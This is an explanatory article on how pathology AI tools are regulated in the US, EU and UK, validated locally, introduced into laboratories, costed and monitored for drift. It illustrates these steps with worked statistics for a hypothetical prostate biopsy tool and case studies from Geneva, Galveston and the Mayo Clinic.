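A tool that marks slides has a fixed task and a short list of possible answers, so testers can count its errors. A generative tool that drafts a pathology report, or answers a doctor's questions about one, can produce any text. The FDA has authorised devices built on foundation models. In September 2026, for example, it cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)), which marks suspected abnormalities but does not write text. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

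On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new laws.

In the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, risk depends on how independently the software acts and on the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels of independence: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under supervision, and fully autonomous action.

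A generative version of the prostate tool could fall almost anywhere on this chart. It might describe the glands in a biopsy, advise the pathologist to order an extra stain, order the stain for the pathologist to approve, or order it without approval. The tool's independence increases with each of these, but an unnecessary stain does little harm. Software that sent out reports of benign biopsies without a pathologist would be at the dangerous end of both axes. A tool's position can also shift during use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the FDA's concern that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on.

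The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence before sale, inspired by the way hospitals assess doctors. The company would first test the software on benchmarks of knowledge, analysis, safety and communication, then confirm the results on real patients' data. Depending on the risk, it could do this with past cases, a silent trial (which the FDA calls "shadow deployment") or a prospective study. The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

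The comparison with doctors has limits. An examination gives a hospital lasting information about a doctor, but many generative tools depend on a foundation model that another company can change at any time. The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, and suggests that model developers could file confidential information with the agency for manufacturers to refer to. Covington points out that the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device.

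Lawyers mainly criticise the paper for lacking details that companies need. Covington says the FDA does not explain which generative tools count as devices, how much evidence each part of the chart would require, or how the chart relates to the three existing risk classes. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers sent hundreds of comments. The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI, though Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

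### Europe and Britain

The European Union regulates slide-reading software under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022. The IVDR puts software for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second highest of four risk classes. A Notified Body must examine the company's evidence before the product can carry a CE mark. The company must show that the feature the software measures is linked to the disease, that the software measures it reliably, and that the results are accurate in the intended patients. The IVDR does not generally require a randomised trial either.

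Under the earlier directive, manufacturers could certify most such software themselves. A 2024 amendment lets class C products that were self-certified under the directive stay on sale until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer met deadlines for applying to a Notified Body and does not significantly change the product. A CE mark on a pathology tool in 2026 may therefore mean that an outside body has reviewed the evidence or only that the manufacturer has declared it sufficient, so a laboratory should ask which applies.

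The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need a Notified Body as "high-risk", which adds requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028, and the next month it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Manufacturers need to check which dates and duties are in force before they plan a launch.

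Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that follow the older European directives. A manufacturer can generally certify slide-reading software itself and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Britain also accepts CE-marked tests, and rules made in 2023 allow this until 2030 for most of them. The MHRA has been preparing stricter rules for AI. It started a testing programme called AI Airlock in 2024 and a national commission on healthcare AI in 2025. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and American officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

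NICE advises the National Health Service on treatments and technologies, a separate role from the regulator's. Its briefing *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2023) describes the product and reports the company's claim that pathologists can review more cases with greater confidence. Such briefings do not license a product or recommend buying it.

### Tools that a laboratory builds for itself

A hospital laboratory could develop the prostate tool itself and use it only on its own patients. American laboratories have long designed their own tests under CLIA, a federal law on laboratory quality. For decades the FDA maintained that these tests were medical devices but generally chose not to enforce its rules on them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end this policy over four years.

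Laboratory organisations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The court held that laboratory-developed tests are professional services, not devices, so Congress had not given the FDA power to regulate them. The FDA withdrew the rule in September 2025.

The ruling concerned laboratory tests in general, which leaves some doubt about AI. Software that a laboratory writes and runs as part of its own test looks much like the service the court described. If the laboratory sold the same program to other hospitals, it would be distributing a product, and the FDA could regulate the program as a device. The FDA's authority is less clear when several hospitals in one network share a program, or when a laboratory builds its tool on a company's foundation model.

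Without FDA review, no outside reviewer has to check the tool's 96% and 90% figures before the laboratory uses it on patients' slides. The laboratory must establish the tool's accuracy itself, and accreditation inspectors may check the records later. A laboratory must also do this when it uses an authorised product outside its label. For example, it cannot rely on the FDA's findings if it runs Paige Prostate on a scanner that the label does not cover.

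The IVDR has an exemption for tests that a health institution makes and uses itself. The institution must have a quality system, publish a declaration about the device, and review its experience of using the device. It must not supply the device to another legal entity or manufacture it on an industrial scale. From the end of 2030 it will also have to show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital that built the prostate tool might then have to show that its version does something commercial products do not, such as work on slides from patients who have had radiotherapy.

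## Introducing a tool in a laboratory

Once a tool is on the market, a laboratory has to decide whether it needs the tool, check it on local slides, connect it to the systems pathologists use, and agree on what to do when its result differs from a pathologist's. A tool the laboratory built itself needs the same steps.

### Choosing a problem worth solving

Frequent tasks do not always slow a laboratory down. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) give routine sorting of benign from malignant tissue as a possible example. They would first use AI for long searches for something rare and for difficult cases on which pathologists often disagree. By this reasoning, the hypothetical prostate tool would help most with tiny tumours and least with obvious ones.

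The laboratory should measure the problem before it looks at products. Suppose a prostate report takes six days: three for processing and scanning, two waiting for a pathologist, and one waiting for extra stains. If the pathologist spends 20 minutes reading the slides, a tool that halves the reading time saves ten minutes, plus any time it cuts from the wait for a pathologist. A tool that prompts the pathologist to order stains on the first morning might save most of a day.

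*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) recommends timing pathologists working without help before anyone builds the tool. A second pathologist can also prepare the software's intended output by hand, to show the most time the tool could save.

An accurate tool can still be of little use if it reports what doctors already expect. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) describes software at Emory University that alerts doctors to bleeding in the brain. The doctors largely ignored it because many alerts were for inpatients who had just had surgery and were expected to have some blood there.

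### Comparing the evidence with local conditions

The laboratory next compares the tool's studies with its own patients, slides and scanners. Suppose a second hospital is considering the prostate tool.

| Feature | In the tool's studies | At the second hospital | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | One model | The same model and a newer one | Test the newer model separately |
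| Earlier treatment | None | One patient in ten has had radiotherapy or hormones | Leave these patients out, or check the tool on them |
| Patients with cancer | Half | A third | Expect 83% of marked sets to contain cancer instead of 91% |
| Timing | Marks shown after the pathologist's reading | Managers want to sort cases before reading | Ask the company for evidence on that use |

The Digital Pathology Association, a professional body, published 15 recommendations that cover much of this work in *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026). The statement recommends that developers and laboratories state the minimum amount of tissue a tool needs and the flaws it cannot handle, such as folds or blur, and that a qualified pathologist oversee every clinical use. The working group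 included people from industry and did not conduct a formal systematic review, so its recommendations are closer to expert consensus than to a summary of trials.

### Checking the scanner and the algorithm separately

Silberman and colleagues recommend that laboratories validate scanning first and the algorithm second. The scanning check confirms that a pathologist can make the same diagnosis from the screen as from the glass slide. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) now require this check. The image must contain all the tissue visible on the slide, and the laboratory director must approve the validation.

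A scanner might fail to detect a pale fragment at the edge of a slide and leave it out of the image. If the only cancer is in that fragment, neither the tool nor a pathologist reading the image can find it. Testing the tool against diagnoses made from the same images would not reveal the fault, because the pathologists would not have seen the fragment either.

The second check has to cover every scanner model the laboratory will use with the tool. Silberman and colleagues cite a tool for finding dividing cells whose F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, differed by 20–40% across three scanners on the same slides.

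For extra scanners, they accept a comparison of the tool's answers on the same slides scanned by the validated scanner and the new one. They give agreement of at least 95% as one example of a threshold and advise a higher one for riskier tasks. On 200 patients, a 95% threshold would allow ten changed answers. If all ten were newly missed cancers, the prostate tool's sensitivity would fall from 96% to 86%, so the laboratory should set separate limits for patients with and without cancer.

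### What the College of American Pathologists requires

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) inspects and accredits laboratories, and the US government accepts its inspections under CLIA. Its 2019 teaching case, *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology*, explains that a laboratory must validate a tool before using it on patients, even if the FDA has authorised it. CLIA and CAP leave the number of validation cases and the pass mark to the laboratory's medical director.

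The case uses as a guide CAP's minimum of 60 cases for validating whole-slide imaging. In its worked example, a laboratory tests a tool on 200 cervical biopsies. The tool must reach 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity for serious disease, and it passes with 96% and 91%.

The *Swiss digital pathology recommendations* require every pathology institute to do its own validation of AI, even if the product is officially certified. They also recommend that a diagnosis made with AI carry a version number linked to the validation.

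CAP has been slower to produce detailed guidance on AI. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024), a CAP concept paper, stated that laboratories had no formal guidelines for checking these systems. It made 15 recommendations, including calculating the sample size in advance. Albert reported in December 2025 that CAP's AI committee planned to submit a fuller guide to a journal in 2026.

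The College of American Pathologists (CAP) updates its accreditation checklists every year. The 2025 edition revised the section on digital pathology and remote reading, including requirements on factors that affect image quality (CAP, *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront*, 2025). According to Newitt (2026), a patient's report must now identify, by address or code, where a remote pathologist read the case. These changes concern images and the people who read them, so the medical director still has to choose the pass mark for an algorithm.

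### How many cancers a local check needs

Suppose a laboratory runs the prostate tool on the stored slides of 60 patients with cancer, and the tool marks all 60. If the tool's true miss rate were 5%, it would mark all 60 only about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power 60), so the laboratory can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives the same answer. When a tool misses none of *n* cancers, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

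If only half the patients in a 60-case check have cancer and the tool detects all 30 cancers, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 10%.

A rule that allows no misses also rejects good tools. The invented tool has a true sensitivity of 96%, so its chance of marking all 60 cancers is 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9%. A laboratory that required a perfect score would reject it about 91% of the time, although it performs exactly as the developers claimed. Allowing a few misses fixes this, but worse tools can then pass if the sample is small.

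| Cancers tested | Misses allowed | Chance that a tool with 96% sensitivity passes | Chance that a tool with 90% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 44% | 12% |
| 60 | 0 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 4 | 91% | 27% |
| 200 | 12 | 94% | 3% |

A check that uses 200 cancers and allows up to 12 misses separates the two tools well. A laboratory with 1,200 sets a year, half of them with cancer, would collect 200 cancers in four months, or could take them from its archive. The medical director should choose the rule before anyone runs the tool, because afterwards it is easy to explain away a miss or raise the limit.

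### Two local checks in practice

The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston tested Ibex's prostate software on 318 archived slides, 104 of them with cancer. Albert reports that the software rated 91% of the cancer slides as high probability and the rest as medium. The laboratory gave the sensitivity as 100% because no cancer slide was rated low, and the specificity as 99% because only two of the 214 benign slides were rated high.

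These two percentages use different cut-offs. A medium rating counts as a detection in the sensitivity, but a medium rating on a benign slide does not count as a false alarm in the specificity. If 20 benign slides were rated medium, counting them as false alarms would lower the specificity to about 90%. With "high" as the cut-off for both, the sensitivity is 91%. The check still supports the laboratory's decision to use the software as a second look, because pathologists there read every slide.

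*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* describes a smaller check, in which the laboratory tested the Ibex software on 20 past cases. The results agreed completely with the original diagnoses and with outside pathologists linked to the company. Even if all 20 cases had been cancers, the true miss rate could have been as high as 14%. The laboratory argues that the risk is small because the pathologist can always see the unaltered slide, so every case is a further test. This safeguard catches only the errors that the pathologist notices, and automation bias will cause some to be missed.

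### A worked example from Geneva

Janowczyk and colleagues describe how one tool went from the first idea to routine use at Geneva University Hospitals, where pathologists work entirely on screen and scan more than 230,000 slides a year. The tool looks for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, on slides already stained by immunohistochemistry. It shows the pathologist the 20 most suspicious areas on each slide, and the pathologist makes the diagnosis.

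The team wrote its acceptance criteria before the final tests.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Every positive slide has the bacterium in at least one of the 20 areas | No positive slide missed |
| Sensitivity and specificity on small image squares at least as good as before | Sensitivity still 93%; specificity up from 88% to 94% |
| Significantly faster diagnosis | 26.7 seconds with the tool and 36.2 without |
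| Average confidence among pathologists of at least 2.7 out of 3 | 2.93 |
| Analysis in under five minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Same scores when run again, and same conclusion on both scanner models | Met |
| More usable slides than if the tool skipped every slide with control tissue | 99 of 103 slides, against 94 |

Laboratories put control tissue, a sample known to contain the bacterium, on the same slide as the patient's tissue to show that the stain has worked. An early version of the tool treated the control tissue as the patient's, which caused false alarms on 5–10% of slides.

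The tool scored 2.5 in the first survey, mostly because of false alarms. The team added a program that filters out dirt and other artefacts, and the score rose to 2.6. The team then retrained the model on squares that pathologists had flagged during routine work, and it scored 2.93 in the third survey. The confidence requirement proved useful, because without a fixed pass mark the hospital might well have accepted the tool at 2.6.

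The 0% rate of missed infections in the last survey is based on only 33 positive slides, so it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 9%. The rules also excluded slides with known faults, such as blur or a set of 20 areas that were all artefacts, although this removed only one slide from the survey. The higher specificity is hard to interpret because the paper gives 630 as both the number of squares added for retraining and the number added to the validation set, and does not make clear whether they are the same squares.

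The hospital could use the tool once the quality officer and managers had signed the validation report, but that use was not yet accredited. External auditors visit about every two years. They accredit the laboratory's controlled use of a tool, not its code, so a laboratory that calls its algorithm accredited is claiming more than the auditors have checked.

### Connecting the tool to the laboratory's systems

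The Geneva team developed and validated the algorithm in three to four months, about as long as it had expected. Connecting the algorithm to the image viewer took much longer than planned because the team had never sent images to the viewer in this way. The whole project took more than three years. Janowczyk and colleagues now advise building a rough working connection early, while the model is still in training.

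In Geneva, the tool starts automatically when a slide reaches the viewer, and its result appears beside the slide. In Galveston, according to Albert, pathologists have to open a second window to see the software's coloured map of suspicious areas. An Emory radiologist told Albert that staff who already use four systems will not log in to a fifth, even for a perfect model.

The tool's timing also has to suit the laboratory's schedule. Galveston's software analyses slides overnight, and the laboratory stops taking same-day stain orders in the late morning. Pathologists look first at the slides with medium or high ratings and order stains for the doubtful ones before the deadline. One pathologist estimates that this has halved the time she spends sorting cases. She still reads every slide later, which takes as long as before.

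The connection must also handle failure. In Geneva, if the tool fails, pathologists read the slides without it, which is safe only if the viewer makes the failure obvious.

### Training staff

Geneva trains pathologists and technicians separately. Pathologists learn how to open and interpret the results, what the tool's known weaknesses are, and how to report an error. Technicians learn how to install the software, read its logs and restart it. Everyone signs a form afterwards, and new pathologists get the same training when they join.

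Users need to know what the tool was not designed to find. CAP's teaching case describes a cervical biopsy that the software classified as "benign reactive", the best fit among its six categories. The cells showed signs of herpes infection, which was not one of the six, so it was up to the pathologist to recognise it. Similarly, an unmarked set from the prostate tool means only that the tool found no sign of prostate cancer. The tissue could still contain an infection or another type of tumour.

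Teaching laboratories must also decide when trainees may use the software. Residents in Galveston have no access of their own, because the department wants them to learn to recognise tumours first. Fellows get access after six months of training.

### Rules for disagreement

Yousef and colleagues want laboratories to have a clear policy for cases where the pathologist and the AI disagree. A laboratory can estimate how much work these cases will create before it starts using the tool. Suppose again that a pathologist alone finds 95 of every 100 cancers, the tool finds 96, and both miss the same three. Among 1,000 patients, half of them with cancer, the tool would mark 60 sets that the pathologist had called benign, of which 50 would be false alarms and 10 would be cancers the pathologist had missed. It would also fail to mark five sets in which the pathologist had found cancer.

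For the 60 sets, the pathologist could look again at the marked area and order immunohistochemistry if still unsure. The laboratory could also send each set to a second pathologist. At ten minutes a set, the review would take ten hours and could find up to ten cancers, which seems a good use of the time. The review would find fewer cancers per hour in a laboratory where cancer is less common.

For the other five, the pathologist's diagnosis should stand, and the laboratory should keep each case as an example of what the tool misses. Otherwise, an unmarked set could lead a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis.

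The policy should also cover the report. CAP advises laboratories to state in the report when they have used a system that the FDA has not authorised. The laboratory should keep both the tool's answer and the pathologist's first opinion on record.

### Starting in steps

Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of everyday hospital uses of AI, recommend measuring current performance first and deciding in advance what results would lead a hospital to expand the use of a tool or withdraw it. For the prostate tool, a laboratory could plan as follows:

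1. Record the stain rate, reporting time and number of corrected reports for three months without the tool.
2. Run the tool silently for a month, and continue only if at least 98% of sets have an answer before the pathologist opens the case.
3. Let two pathologists use it for two months after recording their own diagnoses.
4. Extend it to all pathologists if the stain rate has not risen and no one has changed a correct cancer diagnosis to benign because of the tool.
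5. Switch it off if the share of marked sets moves outside the range seen in the silent month, until someone has found the reason.

These thresholds are only examples. Writing thresholds down beforehand spares the staff who worked hardest on the project from having to decide, after months of effort, whether a disappointing result is good enough.

### Reporting the roll-out

Researchers can use StaRI, the 27-item guideline for implementation studies from 2017, to report a study of such a roll-out. They describe the intervention (here, the prostate tool) separately from the implementation strategy, which is everything the laboratory did to get people to use the tool, such as training and changing the order of work. They also report the local context, how closely staff followed the plan, what staff adapted, and the costs of the strategy.

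Measuring how often pathologists use the tool separately from its effect when they do helps explain disappointing results. Suppose the stain rate falls only from 40% to 38%. If pathologists opened the tool's output for every set, the tool has little effect, and the laboratory should consider dropping it. If they opened it for only one set in five, and stain requests for those sets fell by ten percentage points, the average would also fall by two points. In that case, the laboratory should find out why pathologists don't open it more often.

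StaRI does not require authors to measure patients' health if earlier studies have shown that the intervention works. For most pathology tools there is little such evidence, so a study of the roll-out should usually measure the tool's effects as well.

### Working out the cost

Suppose the prostate tool costs £8 a case, and the laboratory reports 1,000 cases a year. If the tool saves 100 stains a year at £60 each, the laboratory pays £8,000 and saves £6,000, so the tool costs £2,000 net, not counting time. To break even on stains alone, the tool would have to save 134 a year, or its price would have to fall to £6 a case.

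The 100 stains saved must be a net figure. If 20 of the tool's false alarms lead to stains that nobody would otherwise have ordered, the tool has to save 120 elsewhere. The saving also depends on local habits. In Articulate Pro, the share of patients with stain requests fell by 12 percentage points at one hospital and 19 at another. Assuming one £60 stain per patient and that the software caused the whole fall, the tool would cost £800 a year at the first hospital and save £3,400 at the second.

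Saving pathologists' time could close the £2,000 gap. At £100 an hour, that would take 20 hours, or 72 seconds per case. But the laboratory gets the money back only if the saved time reduces overtime or lets it report more cases. The time saving is also uncertain, and in CONFIDENT-P the median reading time per slide was slightly longer with the AI.

Setting up a tool can take more time than it saves in several years of use. Janowczyk and colleagues did not analyse costs, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the time involved. Their tool saves about 9.5 seconds a slide and analyses about 100 slides a week, which comes to roughly 14 hours a year. They estimate that writing a laboratory's first validation plan takes about 100 hours, so the tool would need about seven years to save that much reading time. Later tools should take less time to introduce, since a second plan takes about ten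 hours. Pathologists also reported more confidence and comfort with the tool. Janowczyk and colleagues warn buyers about integration fees and recurring licence charges.

A tool may be worth paying for even if it never saves money. If it finds ten extra cancers at a net cost of £2,000, plus £1,000 for the second pathologist's ten hours, each extra cancer costs £300 to find. However, some of those cancers would never have caused harm, and treating them has costs and side effects. Health economists therefore often express the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how well they live.

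### Reporting an economic evaluation

CHEERS 2022 is a 28-item guideline for reporting economic evaluations. It is mainly useful to readers because authors have to state the choices that determine the answer, which are the comparator, the time horizon, the source and year of the prices, and the perspective (whose costs they count). From the laboratory's perspective, the prostate tool has a net cost of £2,000. From the health service's perspective, the sum would also include the cost of treating the extra cancers found and the savings from treating some of them earlier. Authors also report how uncertain the result is. For the prostate tool, saving 140 stains instead of 100 turns the £2,000 loss into a £400 gain.

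CHEERS-AI, the 2024 extension for AI, adds ten items on topics such as how the AI works with its users, how developers trained and validated it, and whether its performance could change over time. An evaluation that assumed 96% sensitivity for ten years, for example, should explain why the tool would stay that accurate. Like the other reporting guidelines, CHEERS 2022 and CHEERS-AI do not set a price or a level of benefit at which a tool becomes worth buying.

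### What evaluations have found

Claims about savings from AI in pathology go well beyond what has been measured. Patel, Parwani and Satturwar (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*, describe time savings of up to 65% and returns of several million dollars within three years at large centres. They also cite savings of 20–25% of pathologists' time at Ohio State University, where they work. Savings this large may be possible at a few busy centres that report many similar cases, but a smaller laboratory should not assume them.

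Their review also cites a Swedish simulation in which AI cut the number of biopsy cores that pathologists had to read by 80%. That reduction assumes that laboratories trust the software to clear benign cores without a pathologist, which few do. Yousef and colleagues point out that economic models estimate possible value under their own assumptions and do not measure savings at other sites. Haimovich and Fazel likewise say that simulated gains from AI scheduling in operating theatres should not go into a business case as expected savings.

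Studies that time pathologists give firmer figures but cover only part of the work. Yousef and colleagues describe an experiment in which three pathologists looked for breast cancer in 167 lymph node images. With AI, their average time per slide fell from 129 to 58 seconds. The experiment did not measure the time to a finished report, which also includes waiting for slides and stains.

Replacing an expensive test may be a surer way to save money. Silberman and colleagues compare Medicare's price for the ArteraAI prostate test, about $706, with $3,873 for genomic tests with a similar purpose. The health system saves the difference only if doctors order the AI test instead of a genomic test. If they order both, it pays $706 more.

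NICE has assessed more AI in radiology than in pathology. Its early value assessments are quick reviews of promising technologies that still have limited evidence. In 2023 it allowed the NHS to use nine AI tools that outline organs for radiotherapy planning while hospitals collected more evidence. That same year it asked for more research before the NHS used AI to read chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer. Staff can catch mistakes more easily in radiotherapy planning, where a specialist checks and corrects every outline before treatment, than on chest X-rays, where an overlooked cancer may not be found for months.

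## Monitoring and updating a tool in use

A laboratory's local check covers the slides, scanners and staff it had at the time, and any of these can change later. Drift is a change over time in inputs, patients or practice that can alter a tool's performance. Drift is easy to overlook because the software usually keeps producing answers as before.

### What can change

*The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* lists scanner settings, tissue preparation, staining and disease characteristics among the causes of drift in pathology. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* adds new variants of a disease. The computer systems around the tool and the habits of its users can change too. For the hypothetical prostate tool, the signs would differ:

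| What changes | Example | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stain or tissue preparation | A new batch of dye makes nuclei paler | Average slide colour shifts; the tool may miss more cancers |
| Scanner | An update compresses files more strongly | The same glass slide gets a different answer when staff rescan it |
| Patients | Doctors biopsy only men with a suspicious MRI scan | The tool marks more sets, and pathologists also diagnose more cancer |
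| The tool's own software | The manufacturer releases a new version | Answers change on stored slides |
| Connected systems | Someone renames a type of specimen | The tool analyses fewer sets, or none |
| Staff habits | Pathologists stop questioning the marks | They overrule the tool less often, though it is no more accurate |

Drift is not always harmful. If more of the patients have cancer, the tool will mark more sets but may be as accurate as before. Yousef and colleagues describe worsening performance as a risk, not a certainty. They also warn against misusing a well-known study by Vela and colleagues, which found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. Those combinations came from many fields, so the figure does not mean that 91% of pathology tools will get worse.

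### Drift that researchers have measured

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested an AI program on mammograms from 55,916 women at one screening site. At the cut-off chosen beforehand, the program would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests, compared with 5.0% under the existing service. Adjusting the cut-off reduced this to 13.0%. The program's recall rate also rose about threefold after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, although the program itself had not changed, so de Vries and colleagues had to set a separate cut-off for each version of the machines' software. With those cut-offs, the program would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers screening had found.

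*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography system. The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without affecting care, and had to reset the cut-off because the new data differed from the old.

Tools can also stop working altogether. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built and uses in radiology, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email listing the number of runs showed that two of them had fallen to zero. In one case, staff had renamed a type of MRI scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut off an algorithm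 that outlines the prostate, and the clinic retired it because a similar one was already available.

### Tracking what goes in and what comes out

A laboratory can check a tool's inputs as soon as a slide is scanned, before anyone knows the diagnosis. It can record the scanner model, average colour, sharpness, and the amount of tissue spoiled by folds or bubbles. The Mayo Clinic's system raises an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time or a measurement falls outside its previous range.

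The laboratory first needs to know how much its slides normally vary. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* reports that the share of a slide spoiled by artifacts varied by up to 20% among slides from a single department. A change in the inputs also does not show whether the tool's answers have become worse. Pathologists might notice that slides had become bluer while the tool still worked well.

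The simplest output to track is the share of cases the tool flags. Janowczyk and colleagues track the ratio of positive to negative slides and the distribution of scores for the Geneva stomach-infection tool. A control chart plots such a figure over time against upper and lower limits calculated from its normal variation. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* traces the method to manufacturing, where it is used to distinguish ordinary variation from changes with a specific cause.

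Suppose a group of laboratories uses the prostate tool on 200 patients a week, half of them with cancer. The tool should mark 106 of the 200, or 53%. The limits are usually three standard errors either side of the expected figure:

standard error = √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 200) = 3.5 percentage points

The limits are therefore about 42% and 64%. If nothing has changed, a week will fall outside them only about three times in 1,000.

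If a new stain cut the tool's sensitivity from 96% to 86%, the tool would mark 86 patients who have cancer and 10 who don't each week. That is 48% of patients, well inside the chart's limits, even though the tool would miss 14 cancers a week instead of 4. The chance that any one week falls below the lower limit is about 5%, so the laboratories would wait an average of 19 weeks for an alarm. By then the tool would have missed about 190 more cancers than usual.

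A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart finds small changes sooner by adding up weekly results. Each week, the laboratories subtract the number of marked sets from 101, halfway between the normal 106 and the 96 they want to detect. They add the result to a running total, which they never let fall below zero, and investigate when the total passes 25. While the tool works normally, the total stays near zero. After the fall in sensitivity, it grows by about five a week and passes 25 in about six weeks on average. False alarms are about as rare as with the lower limit of the ordinary chart.

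Neither chart can show why the share of marked sets has changed. If the proportion of patients with cancer fell from 50% to 44%, a tool with unchanged accuracy would also mark 48%. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls but the share stays the same, because no chart of the tool's marks would reveal the problem. For example, if sensitivity fell to 86% while the proportion with cancer rose to 57%, the tool would still mark about 53%.

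### Auditing cases with known answers

An audit compares the tool's answers with the diagnoses. Among 100 patients with confirmed cancer, the prostate tool should miss about 4, but at 86% sensitivity it would miss about 14. If the laboratories investigated whenever it missed nine or more, they would investigate a normal tool about 2% of the time and detect the fall to 86% about 95% of the time. At 200 patients a week, they would have 100 cancers after one week. A laboratory with 1,200 sets a year would need two months, which is still quicker than waiting for a control chart.

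The choice of slides determines which faults an audit can find. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends that each laboratory keep a small "challenge set" of slides that vary in stain, thickness, scanner and artefacts, and run the tool on it after every major change. Running a new software version on the stored images would show whether its answers had changed. To find a fault in the scanner, staff would have to scan the glass slides again. Finding a problem with a new stain would require slides from recent patients, because the tissue in the challenge set already has the old stain.

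An audit of recent cancers, like a silent trial, leaves out any that both the tool and the pathologist missed. More cancers will be missed this way if pathologists start to read unmarked sets quickly. A second pathologist should therefore reread a random sample of the sets that both the tool and the first pathologist called benign.

This sample is even more important if software reports cases without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual checks on radiologists' reports disappear when no radiologist writes one. It suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. Waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

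### Recording overrides and incidents

Cases in which pathologists overrule the tool may be the quickest sign of trouble. In the earlier example, where the tool and the pathologist tended to miss the same tiny tumours, a pathologist would find cancer in about one unmarked set among 200 patients. If a new stain made the tool miss ten ordinary tumours a week that pathologists still recognised, that number would rise to about 11. The laboratory could notice this within a week or two without labelling any extra cases.

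*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of another prostate biopsy program, lists what to record for each case, including the software version, the scanner and staining conditions, the AI's answer, the final diagnosis, and whether and why the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer. It also suggests deciding in advance what should trigger a review, such as a rise in missed cancers or repeated image quality failures.

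A fall in overrides may mean that the tool has improved or that automation bias has grown. The laboratory can tell which by comparing overrides with the audit. If the tool still misses four cancers in 100 but pathologists overrule it half as often, automation bias has probably grown.

Staff also need an easy way to report faults. At the Mayo Clinic, users submit a ticket, which the system sorts by severity, and IT staff look for the cause and tell the user when they have fixed the fault. Tickets showed that an algorithm for outlining arteries often failed to produce a result. The median time to finish a case was 44 minutes when specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch and 19 minutes when they could start from the algorithm's. But the clinic began monitoring in earnest only in 2024, five years after the team started work. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*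 describes much of the monitoring in radiology as manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

Yousef and colleagues recommend two thresholds, one that triggers an investigation and one that stops the tool. For the audit of 100 cancers, these might be nine and 15 misses. The laboratory also needs a plan for returning to the previous software version. Yousef and colleagues advise against retraining a model automatically whenever something shifts. If a scanner fault caused the problem, retraining would fit the model to faulty images, and its performance could drop again once engineers repaired the scanner.

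### What recalls show

When a fault affects many hospitals, the manufacturer may recall the device, which means correcting it or taking it off the market. For software, the correction is often an update. Two studies have counted recalls of AI devices authorised by the FDA.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
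| Timing | 43.4% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Link with clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (1.6 to 4.7) | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

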